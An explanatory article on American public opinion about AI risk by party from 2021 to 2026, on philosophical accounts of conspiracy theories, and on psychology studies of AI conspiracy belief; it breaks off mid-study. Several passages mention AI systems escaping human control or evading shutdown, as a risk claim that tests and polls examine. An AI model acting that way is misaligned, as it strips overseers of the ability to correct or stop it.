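# Public Opinion on AI Risk by Political Group, and Conspiracy Theories about AI and Biotechnology

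## What counts as a risk claim and what as a conspiracy theory

Pollsters have been asking the public about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) for several years, mostly in the United States, and they find more worry than hope. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026, found that 39% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years and 18% expected a positive one. Some people hold a different kind of belief, that a hidden elite uses AI, or new biotechnology such as vaccines and laboratory-grown meat, to control people. The two are often confused. Someone who warns about AI may be called a conspiracy theorist, and someone who alleges a secret plot may defend the claim by pointing to a real danger.

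A risk claim is a statement that a technology may cause harm, and it can be true without anyone plotting in secret. A conspiracy theory is an explanation that attributes events to a group acting secretly and with harmful intent. The explanation may be true or false. A politician or broadcaster uses conspiracy framing when they present a technology, or the people who warn about it, as part of a secret plan without spelling out a theory.

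### The risks that polls ask about

"AI risk" can refer to anything from a data leak to human extinction. The Annenberg researchers asked about everyday harms one at a time, and 69% of respondents expected a negative effect on personal privacy, 61% on children's safety online, 58% on jobs and 51% on the accuracy of news. People can judge these harms partly from what they have already seen, but misuse, loss of control and extinction are harder to judge that way. Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm, for instance to design a biological weapon. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people who run it and they cannot stop it. Extinction means the death of all humans, and people who fear it from AI mostly expect it to result from misuse or loss of control.

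Polls do not always distinguish between the risks. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between no regulation and mandatory standards against extreme risks, with bioweapons and escape from human control as the examples. The standards won by 78% to 8%. That 78% includes both voters who fear terrorists and voters who fear AI itself, and the figure does not show how many there are of each.

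The wording of a question affects the answers even when the risk is the same. In late June 2025 YouGov (2025) asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 43% answered "very" or "somewhat". Seven weeks later, in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents could pick from a list the three causes of human extinction they thought most likely, and only 16% picked robots or AI. Opinion probably didn't change that much in seven weeks. In June respondents rated their concern about a single danger, and it is easy to say you are somewhat concerned. In August they could pick only three dangers, so someone who thought extinction by AI quite possible, but nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic more likely, would have left AI out.

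Other wordings produce results in between. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) polled 3,008 registered voters, and 27% called extinction from AI likely. The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk) asked people to name three events that could wipe out humanity within a century, without giving them a list. AI was named by 24%, up from 7% in December 2022, though the sample was only 300 people from a paid survey site and the report describes its own method as rough. Worrying about AI also differs from treating it as a priority, since only 6% of the voters in The Argument's poll put AI among their top two issues.

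### How to read a poll

Annenberg uses a probability panel, which recruits people at random so that everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, whose members volunteer. It then weights the answers, counting some people more than others so that the sample matches the country on traits such as age, education and past vote. In the August 2025 poll the weights ran from 0.052 to 5.115, so the most heavily weighted respondent counted about a hundred times as much as the least. Weighting corrects for the traits a pollster measures but may miss others, such as a fondness for technology among people who enjoy online surveys.

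The margin of error is the distance by which a result may miss the true figure through the luck of the draw. By convention it covers 95 samples out of 100. For a result near 50% the formula is

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(D × 0.25 / n)

where n is the number of respondents and D, the design effect, is a penalty for weighting. Annenberg's survey had a D of 1.67, and with 1,320 people the margin comes to about 3.5 points. Smaller groups do worse. If the penalty is the same in every group, the margin is about 5 points for Annenberg's 643 Democrats, 5.6 for its 515 Republicans and 10 for its 157 independents. A gap between the two parties carries the error of both, so anything under 7 or 8 points may be luck. Fox News prints a reminder under its own polls that error is higher in subgroups, and that question wording and order can influence results too. The margin of error takes no account of those.

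Quoting only one YouGov question could make either party look more worried about extinction. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI as a likely cause of extinction. The sample included 286 Republicans, so the six-point gap could be chance. Even if the gap is real, 56% of Democrats used one of their three picks on climate change, against 12% of Republicans, which left Democrats less room to pick AI. When YouGov asked in 2026 about concern that "a technology" would end the human race, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. The two questions don't measure the same fear, because "a technology" also includes nuclear weapons.

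Polls also differ in whom they count as Democrats or Republicans. Many Americans call themselves independents but vote fairly reliably for one side, so pollsters often ask them a second question. The AI Policy Institute (2026), for example, asked which party they would typically lean towards if they had to choose. Those who name a party are called leaners, and many polls count them with that party. Annenberg does, which leaves 12% of its sample as independents, while YouGov's August table lists 39%. Annenberg's "Republicans" therefore include people with a looser tie to the party than YouGov's "Republicans", and this alone may explain a difference between the two polls.

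Polarisation is a widening gap between the average views of opposing parties' supporters. Showing it takes at least two polls that use the same question and the same way of sorting people. A party cue, a signal from party leaders about what position supporters should take, can widen the gap without any news about the technology itself. Individual answers also change more than totals do. Annenberg asked largely the same people about AI's impact on the country in spring and summer 2026. The share expecting a negative impact fell only slightly, from 42% to 39%, but the correlation between people's first and second answers was only 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept their place relative to the rest.

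### The parts of a conspiracy theory

Polls of this kind measure belief in risk claims. Psychologists measure belief in AI conspiracies with separate questionnaires, which need a definition of a conspiracy theory. *Of Conspiracy Theories*, by the philosopher Brian Keeley (1999), defines one as an explanation of an event in which a fairly small group of people, acting in secret, plays a significant causal part. Later writers keep returning to this definition. The group need not be all-powerful, and Keeley points out that it acts in secret because others would stop it if they knew. He treats harmful intent as a further feature of the theories that trouble him, and says he knows of no popular theory about powerful people who secretly do good.

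An explanation that involves a group acting in secret with harmful intent can still be true. In the Watergate affair, President Nixon's circle covered up its part in a burglary at the opposing party's offices. In the Iran-Contra affair, officials of the Reagan government secretly sold arms to Iran and passed money to rebels in Nicaragua. Both plots were exposed, and Keeley concedes that both meet every item on his list of warning signs.

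A bad conspiracy theory usually treats missing evidence as proof. The believer expects to find no tracks because plotters hide them, and takes a thick official report against the theory as a sign of how hard someone is working on the cover-up. Keeley has some sympathy for this reasoning, because Nixon really did obstruct his investigators, and a strict rule against theories that explain away contrary evidence would have ended the Watergate inquiry too early. But he objects that, over time, each failed search adds members to the supposed plot, until the believer has to distrust nearly every institution that people learn from. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168 people, some claimed that agents of one federal bureau had known of the plan and covered up their failure to stop it. When the FBI investigated and reported no such thing, believers had to conclude that the FBI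 was also involved, as were reporters who must have discovered the truth and kept quiet.

Suppose a careful search would find traces of a real plot nine times in ten, and would find nothing if there were no plot. If the search finds nothing, the odds that the plot exists fall to a tenth of what they were. If the plot involved only two people with one small secret, the search might succeed one time in twenty, and finding nothing would barely lower the odds. An empty search doesn't raise the odds in either case. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* (2020) argues that missing evidence does undermine a theory once people have looked for it and failed to find it, and that more ambitious plots are harder to keep quiet.

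### Whether to distrust the whole class

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, Karl Popper thought that conspiracies happen but seldom succeed, because few things turn out as anyone intended. Philosophers now disagree about whether conspiracy theories deserve suspicion as a class. Generalists think they do, while particularists want to judge each theory on its evidence. Boudry and Napolitano (2023), who are generalists, describe a campaign of more than a decade against their position and report that most philosophers have come to accept particularism.

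In *Some Conspiracy Theories*, M R. X. Dentith (2023) defends particularism. Dentith objects that generalists judge theories nobody has investigated by the record of discredited ones, which were discredited because people investigated them one at a time. Dentith grants that some conspiracy theories serve as propaganda and that some believers ignore all counter-evidence. Because these complaints apply only to some theories and believers, they are useful things to check in a particular case, but they don't justify dismissing a claim because of its label.

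Maarten Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, argues that conspiracies are hard to hide because a past event leaves many effects, and a culprit has to erase each of them separately. That is difficult for a lone murderer and much harder for a large group that plans together over months. Even the American intelligence agencies and the Soviet secret police failed to keep some embarrassing plots hidden. Boudry admits that we only know about the conspiracies that came out, but he still thinks a theory deserves suspicion from the start if its plotters have to be unnaturally clever and the same story would fit any evidence.

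Thorpe and Kallestrup, in *Genuine Generalism*, call this dispute in its usual form merely verbal, and that seems largely right. Dentith counts Watergate as a conspiracy theory, while Boudry does not, because he reserves the term for defective theories. Both agree that some plots are real and that it can be reasonable to believe in them. The remaining disagreement is partly about a question of fact, namely what share of the theories that nobody has yet investigated would hold up, and no one has a count. Noordhof (2025), in *Subcategory Generalism about Conspiracy Theories*, takes a middle position, that only theories with certain bad features warrant suspicion. Dentith (2026) has since told a conference that generalism is either too weak to justify dismissing anything or untrue.

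Someone who uses "conspiracy theory" in the neutral sense will probably sound as if they are calling a belief nonsense. Boudry cites experiments by Napolitano and Reuter in which ordinary speakers mostly used the term to judge an idea's quality.

### Three statements about AI

"AI systems may escape human control" is a risk claim. Its truth does not depend on whether the industry's engineers and executives are honest, or on the motives of the people who make the claim. It is about how the systems behave, so the evidence comes from tests that give a system the chance to evade an instruction or a shutdown, records of what systems have done in use, and attempts to break the safeguards. The claim would weaken if those attempts kept failing as systems became more capable.

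"AI companies lobby against rules that would cost them money" describes a small group pursuing its own advantage, but companies can do this openly, and American law requires federal lobbyists to register and report their clients and income. Those filings, along with letters to regulators and testimony in Congress, can confirm the statement or show that a given company backed a costly rule. Adding that a company hides dangerous test results from the authorities turns the statement into a conspiracy theory. It might well be true, and internal documents or the word of former employees could support it.

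The claim "Data centres are built so that elites can replace the population" has all the parts of a conspiracy theory: a group (the elites), a harmful aim, and a secret, since the owners give a different purpose for the buildings. Data centres are warehouses of computers that run AI systems. Evidence for the claim would have to connect the elites to that aim, through plans, budgets or insiders with documents. Building permits, power contracts and customer accounts can be used to check the ordinary explanation, that companies build data centres to sell computing. A plot on this scale would also need builders, electricity companies, local officials and investors in many places to keep silent, so a search that finds no evidence counts heavily against it. A believer who replies that the elites destroyed the documents is making the move Keeley describes. The related worry that AI will replace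 workers is a risk claim, and it can be true without a plot.

In RAND's *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming* (2023), the behavioural scientist Douglas Yeung predicted that AI would attract theories of this third kind because it comes from big technology companies and government agencies that many people already distrust, and because nobody can fully explain how it reaches its answers. He based this on earlier cases, including the attacks on British phone masts over a supposed link between 5G and COVID-19, and gave no figures on how many people believed such theories about AI.

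## American opinion on AI by party, 2021 to 2026

The Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan research organisation, has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew recruits its panel at random and groups people who lean towards a party with that party's supporters, so the series is nearly suitable for testing polarisation. In 2021, Republicans were more worried than Democrats. By June 2025 the two parties were about equally worried, and by the autumn of 2026 other pollsters were finding Democrats clearly more worried.

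### Concern in the Pew series

In November 2021, 37% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI. Among Democrats the share was 31%, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), so among Republicans it was probably in the forties. The 2021 questionnaire explained that AI programs learn human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. Pew dropped this explanation in 2022, but 38% of all adults were more concerned than excited that year, so the change in wording probably had little effect.

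The total then jumped to 52% in August 2023, months after ChatGPT's public debut, and every reading since has been between 50% and 52%. But the parties moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults, the concerned share of Democrats rose from 46% to 51%, while that of Republicans fell from 59% to 50%, closing a 13-point gap. Of the 20 points Democrats gained between 2021 and 2025, 15 came by the summer of 2023, while Joe Biden was president.

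Pew asked 3,488 adults again in June 2026, and 52% were more concerned than excited about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks that figure down by age but not by party, so the published party series ends a year earlier.

Two surveys from early 2026 provide some of the missing data. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February Pew survey of 5,119 adults, in which 43% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about AI's impact on the country in February and March, and the corresponding figures were 45% and 38%. Annenberg's seven-point difference could be due to chance, but Pew's six-point difference is less likely to be, because its groups are several times larger. Democrats were probably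 a little more pessimistic than Republicans by then.

### The reversal in trust

Trust moved much further than concern. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares how many people had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively in 2024 and in February 2026. Among Republicans the share fell from 70% to 61%. Among Democrats it rose from 54% to 74%. Subtracting the Democratic figure from the Republican one gives

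2024: 70 − 54 = 16

2026: 61 − 74 = −13

change in the gap: 16 − (−13) = 29 points

Democrats account for 20 of the 29 points and Republicans for 9. If the 2024 and 2026 samples were about the same size, the margin of error on the swing is around 5 points, so chance can't explain it.

In the same surveys, Pew asked about confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats lacked confidence. By 2026, the share had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats. This 13-point swing in the gap between the parties was less than half as large as the swing on the earlier question.

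The obvious explanation is the change of president. Biden was in office in 2024 and Donald Trump in 2026, and people asked about "the government" may well think of whoever runs it. If so, Democrats should have become the more distrustful party soon after Trump took office in January 2025, and they had done so within about ten weeks. In late March 2025 Pew asked 3,605 adults how far they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 56% of Democrats expressed distrust, against 38% of Republicans. The wording differs from the confidence question, so the levels aren't comparable. Democrats hadn't given up on regulation as such, since 54% of them trusted the European Union to regulate AI, while only 36% trusted the United States.

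The change of president does not fully explain these shifts in opinion. Democrats moved more than twice as far as Republicans, and most Republicans still lack confidence in a government their own party runs. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, on a May 2026 poll, likewise describes Republicans as divided on whether government policy will ensure appropriate use. The change of president also does not explain why opinions of AI companies split, since the election did not replace the companies.

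The companies' closeness to the administration could explain that part. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the most visible companies in the United States, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Washington Times, 2026). Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok also had growing gaps in the same direction. Anthropic, the one AI company known for a public fight with the administration, had a gap of only 1 point. Earlier in 2026, Trump and his defence secretary had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

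That fits, but Anthropic is only one company, and Harris first included it in 2026, so there is no earlier score to compare. One might also have expected Republicans to turn against Anthropic and Democrats to embrace it, in which case Democrats would have rated it higher than Republicans did. John Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, attributes the other firms' shift to their innovation and market dominance, but he doesn't say why those qualities should impress Republicans more than Democrats.

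In Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026), which Morning Consult ran in December 2025, 54% of respondents thought the administration was too close to Big Tech and 26% did not. Asked who benefits most when the president makes AI policy, 49% chose Big Tech and 7% chose ordinary consumers and families. The sponsor campaigns against large technology companies, and the poll's opposing statement combined two claims, that the administration is not too close to Big Tech and that it decides by what is best for the country. Some respondents might have accepted the first claim but not the second. The poll also measured only how common the belief is, not whether it has changed anyone's trust in AI companies.

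A third possibility is that people changed their minds about the technology itself. Some clearly did, because Democrats' concern rose 15 points before August 2023, too early for Trump's second term to explain it. But Democrats were still the more confident party in the 2024 trust figures, so that earlier rise can't have caused the reversal that followed. There is less evidence that people changed their minds after 2024. Total concern in the Pew series was 51% in 2024 and 52% in 2026, and the party gaps in early 2026 were much smaller than a 29-point swing.

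The company figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the 29-point swing is specific to the government. If whatever soured Democrats and reassured Republicans about AI companies changed their confidence in the government by the same amount, it accounts for 13 points. The change of president is the most likely explanation for the other 16. Its share may be larger, because dislike of Trump could have spread to companies that people associate with him. Either way, most of the swing is about who is in charge of AI.

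### The polls of autumn 2026

Three polls from September and October 2026 show where the parties stood shortly before the midterm elections. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a joint polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which interviewed 2,140 adults from its probability panel between September 24 and 28. Of those adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The share who thought it was too fast was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

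ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) covers a poll by ABC, The Washington Post and Ipsos. According to The Pulse of NH's full reprint of the article, the poll interviewed 2,545 adults from a probability panel between October 9 and 13. Overall, 57% said AI was "bad for society", including 63% of Democrats, 58% of independents and 47% of Republicans, while 51% of Republicans called it good. Asked about AI's effect on them personally, 57% of Republicans said it was good and 55% of Democrats said it was bad.

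For the third poll, the University of Georgia telephoned 1,000 likely Georgia voters between October 7 and 15 for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Nearly seven in ten wanted the government to do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves, including 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans. Because the question made self-regulation the alternative, people who trust neither government nor companies may have picked government as the lesser evil.

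The table shows these results alongside the Pew series and an earlier poll on jobs from CBS News (2026). The second-to-last column is the Democratic figure minus the Republican one, so a positive number means more Democrats hold the view.

| View, and when people gave it | Republicans | Democrats | Gap | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| More concerned than excited, 2023 | 59% | 46% | −13 | Pew Research Center |
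| More concerned than excited, June 2025 | 50% | 51% | +1 | Pew Research Center |
| Little or no confidence in government on AI, 2024 | 70% | 54% | −16 | Pew Research Center |
| Little or no confidence in government on AI, February 2026 | 61% | 74% | +13 | Pew Research Center |
| Little or no confidence in AI companies, 2024 | 60% | 59% | −1 | Pew Research Center |
| Little or no confidence in AI companies, February 2026 | 53% | 65% | +12 | Pew Research Center |
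| AI will reduce the number of jobs, May 2026 | 56% | 74% | +18 | CBS News |
| AI is developing too fast, September 2026 | 54% | 76% | +22 | Labow |
| AI is bad for society, October 2026 | 47% | 63% | +16 | ABC News |
| High risk that people lose the ability to decide without AI, October 2026 | 55% | 68% | +13 | ABC News |
| High risk of more economic inequality, October 2026 | 36% | 66% | +30 | ABC News |
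| High risk of human extinction, October 2026 | 24% | 40% | +16 | ABC News |
| Government does too little to regulate AI, October 2026 | 54% | 80% | +26 | The Pulse of NH |
| Government should do more to regulate AI, Georgia, October 2026 | 61% | 82% | +21 | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |

Party gaps were much wider in autumn 2026 than at the beginning of the year, but differences between the polls may explain some of the change, so it can't be confidently attributed to the president's September posts calling AI warnings a hoax. The change looks especially sharp on the speed of AI, because 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said "too quickly" in the Economist/YouGov poll of about June 1 (YouGov, 2026). That poll used an opt-in panel, while the September poll used for this comparison drew on a probability panel, and the questions and the sorting of independents may differ too. CBS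 News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that views did not closely follow age or party in a poll of 2,051 adults on September 16 to 18.

The polls show hardly any shift in opinion on regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's February and March poll, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little. In the ABC poll in October, the figures were 80% and 54%. These are again different polls, but if Trump's posts had turned many Republicans against regulating AI, the Republican figure for October should be well below the earlier one.

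### What the parties share and what divides them

Most of the agreement between Democrats and Republicans on AI is between majorities of different sizes. Most people in both parties think AI is developing too fast, expect it to reduce the number of jobs and want more regulation, but the share who hold each view is at least 18 points higher among Democrats. The parties differ more on regulation than on extinction, even though regulation has majority support in both and only a minority of each thinks the risk of extinction is high.

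The two parties come closest to agreement in the strict sense on human control of AI. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The shares were similar among Republicans and Democrats. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), a copy of the AP's report on the poll, Republicans attach more importance to economic growth and to competing with countries such as China, while Democrats attach more to limiting environmental harm.

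Keeping AI under human control is an easy priority to agree on, because the survey question includes no obvious downside and nobody campaigns against it. A Republican who thinks loss of control is very unlikely can still call preventing it important. This may explain why the parties agree on human control even though 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans see a high risk of extinction.

A poll can also show high agreement because it counts people who see only some risk along with those who see a lot. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents saw at least some risk to society from AI. Because these shares are so high in every group, they might differ little even if one group worried more. The ABC poll asked about "high" risk and found differences, although majorities of both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking secure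 computer systems and of AI eliminating many jobs.

The extinction result is better evidence of a party difference than the YouGov results of 2025 and 2026, because ABC asked about AI by name and on its own. The pollsters asked several questions of only half the sample. If extinction was one of them, the margin of error on the difference between the parties would be around 7 points, well below the 16-point gap. "High risk" is still vague, since one respondent may mean a better-than-even chance while another may consider a one-in-twenty chance of extinction high because the outcome is so terrible.

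The parties differ most on inequality, by 30 points. Income doesn't seem to explain the gap, because similar majorities at every income level saw a high risk. More likely, people are applying an old political disagreement to a new technology, as they seem to do when AP-NORC asks about the environment or competition with China. This explanation doesn't work for extinction, which has no history as a party issue.

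Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. In the ABC poll, the figures were 26%, 19% and 49%. In a Fox News poll from April 17 to 20, reported in *Meta's $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (Fox News, 2026), the Democrats led the Republicans 51% to 46%. The Fox News figures leave almost nobody undecided, so they mostly show which party people lean toward when they have to choose.

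Voters also see AI regulation as urgent. In a Fox News poll from May, 40% said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address it, and 37% said very urgent (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But few voters in The Argument's poll treated AI as a priority. Few people want to end AI development altogether. In the September CBS poll, most thought the country needed AI to compete, and they preferred slowing development to stopping it.

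### Differences within the parties

Republicans differ among themselves mainly about the president. In the ABC poll, about six in ten Republicans identify with Trump's MAGA movement, and 80% of them approve of how he is handling AI. Among the rest, 49% approve and 50% disapprove, which works out to about 68% approval across the party. But 54% of Republicans also think the government does too little to regulate AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of Republicans hold both views (68 + 54 − 100 = 22).

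MAGA and other Republicans differ less on AI itself than on the president's handling of it. In the April Fox poll, 57% of MAGA Republicans had a favourable view of AI, compared with 53% of all Republicans. If MAGA supporters made up six in ten Republicans in that poll too, about 47% of the others had a favourable view. The gap would be 10 points, compared with 31 on the president's handling of AI.

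Pollsters seldom break down results by age and sex within each party, so these figures cover Americans of all parties. Young adults' views have changed most. Pew found that 31% of those under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 55% in June 2026, while the share who were mainly excited fell from 25% to 11%. Concern was slightly higher in 2026 among people aged 65 and over, at 59%. But young adults are the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of under-30s expected a negative effect, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over, who were also the most likely to be unsure. In the ABC poll, 65% of under-30s called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over.

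Polls differ on whether young people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In Pew's survey of June 2026, 73% of under-30s thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, up from 61% in 2024 and slightly above the 71% of all adults. In a CBS poll a month earlier, 57% of under-30s expected a decrease, the lowest share of any age group, and 21% expected an increase. A month seems too short for opinion to have changed this much. The difference may be partly due to wording, since Pew let people answer "not sure" and the published CBS results don't include that answer.

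Women are more negative about AI than men. In Pew's February survey, 43% of women and 36% of men expected AI to have a bad effect on society, and 68% of women and 58% of men thought it was advancing too quickly. Men were almost evenly split on how AI would affect them personally, with 29% expecting a good effect and 27% a bad one, while 17% of women expected a good effect and 33% a bad one. Men and women did not differ on jobs in the CBS poll, where 65% of each expected losses. Asian American adults were the only racial group more likely to expect a good effect on themselves than a bad one, by 41% to 20%.

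Age can explain only a small part of the 16-point gap between the parties. The Democratic Party does better among the young, and people under 30 are 12 points more likely than people of 40 and over to call AI bad for society. But if under-30s made up 25% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans, the extra young people would add only about 0.10 × 12 = 1.2 points to the Democratic figure. The same calculation for sex gives an even smaller number, unless the parties differ far more in their share of women than in their share of young people.

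There is little evidence on religion. The Fox poll lists Catholics among the groups with a favourable view, at 52%, about the same as Republicans. It doesn't separate Catholic Republicans from Catholic Democrats, and 52% is too close to half to support much of a conclusion.

### Whether the pattern is American

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew has surveyed (Faverio and Kikuchi 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). Overall levels of concern don't show whether the left and right disagree about AI in those countries.

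In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) studied that question by surveying 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Of these, 2,012 were American. Respondents first rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. They then compared pairs of invented proposals that differed in whether they favoured safety or innovation, government or company control, and national or international rules. This let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Overall, respondents preferred proposals that favoured safety to those that favoured innovation by 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of either of the other two features.

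People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation. After controlling for perceived risk, neither left–right ideology nor trust in government made a significant difference. Lundgren and Tallberg also compared the proposal choices of left-wing and right-wing respondents directly, without that control, and found no difference. The direct comparison is needed because, if ideology affects support for regulation by shaping how risky AI seems, controlling for perceived risk would hide that effect.

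So there doesn't seem to be a general tendency for the left to want safety-minded AI rules and the right to oppose them. An American party gap could still exist, since Americans were only a seventh of the pooled sample and party loyalty isn't the same as ideology. Loyalty seems to matter more, because in the Pew figures the parties switched places on trust within two years, too quickly for a change in basic political values. Neither Pew's international survey nor the seven-country study followed party supporters in another country through a change of government, which would be a stronger test.

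## Studies of who believes conspiracy theories about AI

The polls show how many people in each party worry about AI, but pollsters seldom ask whether people suspect a conspiracy. Psychologists have only recently begun to measure this, mostly in online studies of a few hundred people. Their experiments provide fairly good evidence about which descriptions of AI arouse suspicion, but weaker evidence about how many people believe conspiracy theories about AI, because some of the statements researchers use to detect such beliefs are close to ordinary warnings.

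### Why some AI systems arouse suspicion

Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025), in *Suspicious of AI?*, ran four studies with 1,897 participants. They distinguished conspiracy theories in which powerful people use AI to monitor or control everyone else from those in which the AI itself does so. They expected belief in both kinds to depend on how much autonomy and interdependence people see in AI. Autonomy is the degree to which a system can act without human instruction, and interdependence is the degree to which its interests match the user's. For example, a shopping app has higher interdependence if it recommends whatever suits the buyer than if it recommends whatever profits its maker.

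The researchers reason that an autonomous system is more capable, so it can do more damage if misused, and that it may also sacrifice something people value to reach its goal. A system with low interdependence may use what it knows against the user. Both properties should make AI feel threatening, and earlier research had found that people who feel threatened are more inclined to believe conspiracy theories.

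In Study 1, 300 Americans from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, rated AI in general on both properties, as well as on its intelligence and its transparency, meaning how easily lay people can understand its decisions. Then they rated their agreement with ten statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Five statements described plots by humans, such as governments and corporations using AI to monitor people constantly. The other five described plots by the AI itself, such as collecting information in order to control humanity.

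Belief in these statements had a correlation of .32 with perceived autonomy and −.19 with perceived interdependence. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 10% for autonomy and 4% for interdependence. The correlation with intelligence was only .09, which could be chance, and the correlation with transparency was .00. People who found AI's decisions easy to understand were, on average, as suspicious as those who didn't. Zhao and colleagues asked about the system's decisions and not about the honesty of the companies behind it, so this result doesn't show that openness is useless.

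A survey like this can't show whether autonomy causes suspicion or suspicious people imagine AI as more autonomous. So in Study 2, Zhao and colleagues had 400 Americans read about ShopWise, an invented AI that recommends products in a shopping app. Each person read one of four descriptions, chosen at random. The descriptions varied in whether ShopWise needed instructions from users and whether it served the interests of the app's developers or its users. Study 3 repeated the design with 400 other Americans and ChatBanker, an invented chatbot in a banking app, which served either the bank or the customer. Study 4 used the shopping app again, with 400 Americans and 397 Chinese participants. The table gives the average agreement with five conspiracy statements about the app, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

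| Scenario | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Serves the company | Serves the user |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shopping app, United States | 2.83 | 3.74 | 3.61 | 2.97 |
| Banking chatbot, United States | 2.59 | 3.13 | 3.10 | 2.60 |
| Shopping app, United States and China | 2.73 | 3.43 | 3.45 | 2.70 |

Both properties had the predicted effect every time. The largest effect, for autonomy in the first shopping scenario, was about 0.6 of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread), which is substantial for a short text about an imaginary app. But every average in the table is below 4, the middle of the scale, so participants on the whole leaned towards rejecting the statements, and the descriptions changed how firmly they did so.

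Some of the added suspicion was also reasonable. One of the statements was that governments or corporations use ShopWise to collect personal information to control society. Someone who has just read that the app works for its developers, not its users, has reason to suspect that it is used to collect personal information, though not that the purpose is to control society. An increase of half a point may mean that people became more conspiratorial, or that they drew a sensible conclusion from what they had read.

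Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a sense of threat explained the effects. In Study 1, belief in the conspiracy statements had a correlation of .63 with the feeling that AI threatens society, and this feeling explained the link with both properties better than feeling personally threatened or powerless did. In the experiments, perceived threat to society accounted for part of the effect of autonomy only in the shopping scenario, and part of the effect of interdependence only in the banking scenario. Study 4 and an analysis that pooled all the studies supported threat to society as a partial explanation for both effects. (The published table for the pooled analysis gives each indirect effect the opposite sign from the separate studies, probably because someone swapped the two sets of figures.) The researchers measured threat but did not vary it, so the conspiracy belief could also come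 first, since someone who comes to believe that an app spies for the government will probably feel that society is under threat.

### Americans and Chinese compared

In Study 4, the Americans believed the conspiracy statements more than the Chinese participants did. The Americans also worried more about privacy, which Zhao and colleagues think explains the difference. It may, but the samples also differed in age and education. The Chinese participants were almost seven years younger on average, and about 92% of them had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 57% of the Americans. Chinese participants may also have been more guarded about a statement that mentions governments controlling society.

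Autonomy mattered about equally in both countries, although the researchers had predicted that it would matter more in the United States because their description of it touched on privacy. Interdependence accounted for 14% of the variation in belief in China and only 1% in the United States, a difference they had not predicted. Part of the reason is that, relative to the spread of answers, the description of interdependence changed Chinese participants' view of whose interests the app served about twice as much as it changed Americans'. But its effect on conspiracy beliefs was about three and a half times as large in China as in the United States, so something else must have contributed.

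Americans may suspect a shopping app whatever its description says. But the Americans in Study 2 responded more strongly to nearly the same text, so the American figure in Study 4 may be an underestimate.

### Autonomy and sentience

AI in films and novels often both acts on its own and has feelings, so people who read that a system is autonomous may imagine that it is also sentient, meaning able to sense and feel. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, tried to separate the two in four experiments with 2,702 Americans. Participants read about Corion, an invented assistant that does calculations and searches for information. The autonomous version switched itself on when a cool breeze came into the room, stopped its calculations and started reading about wind. The sentient version took intense pleasure in the breeze. Participants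 then rated, among other things, how much AI may harm people, including future generations.

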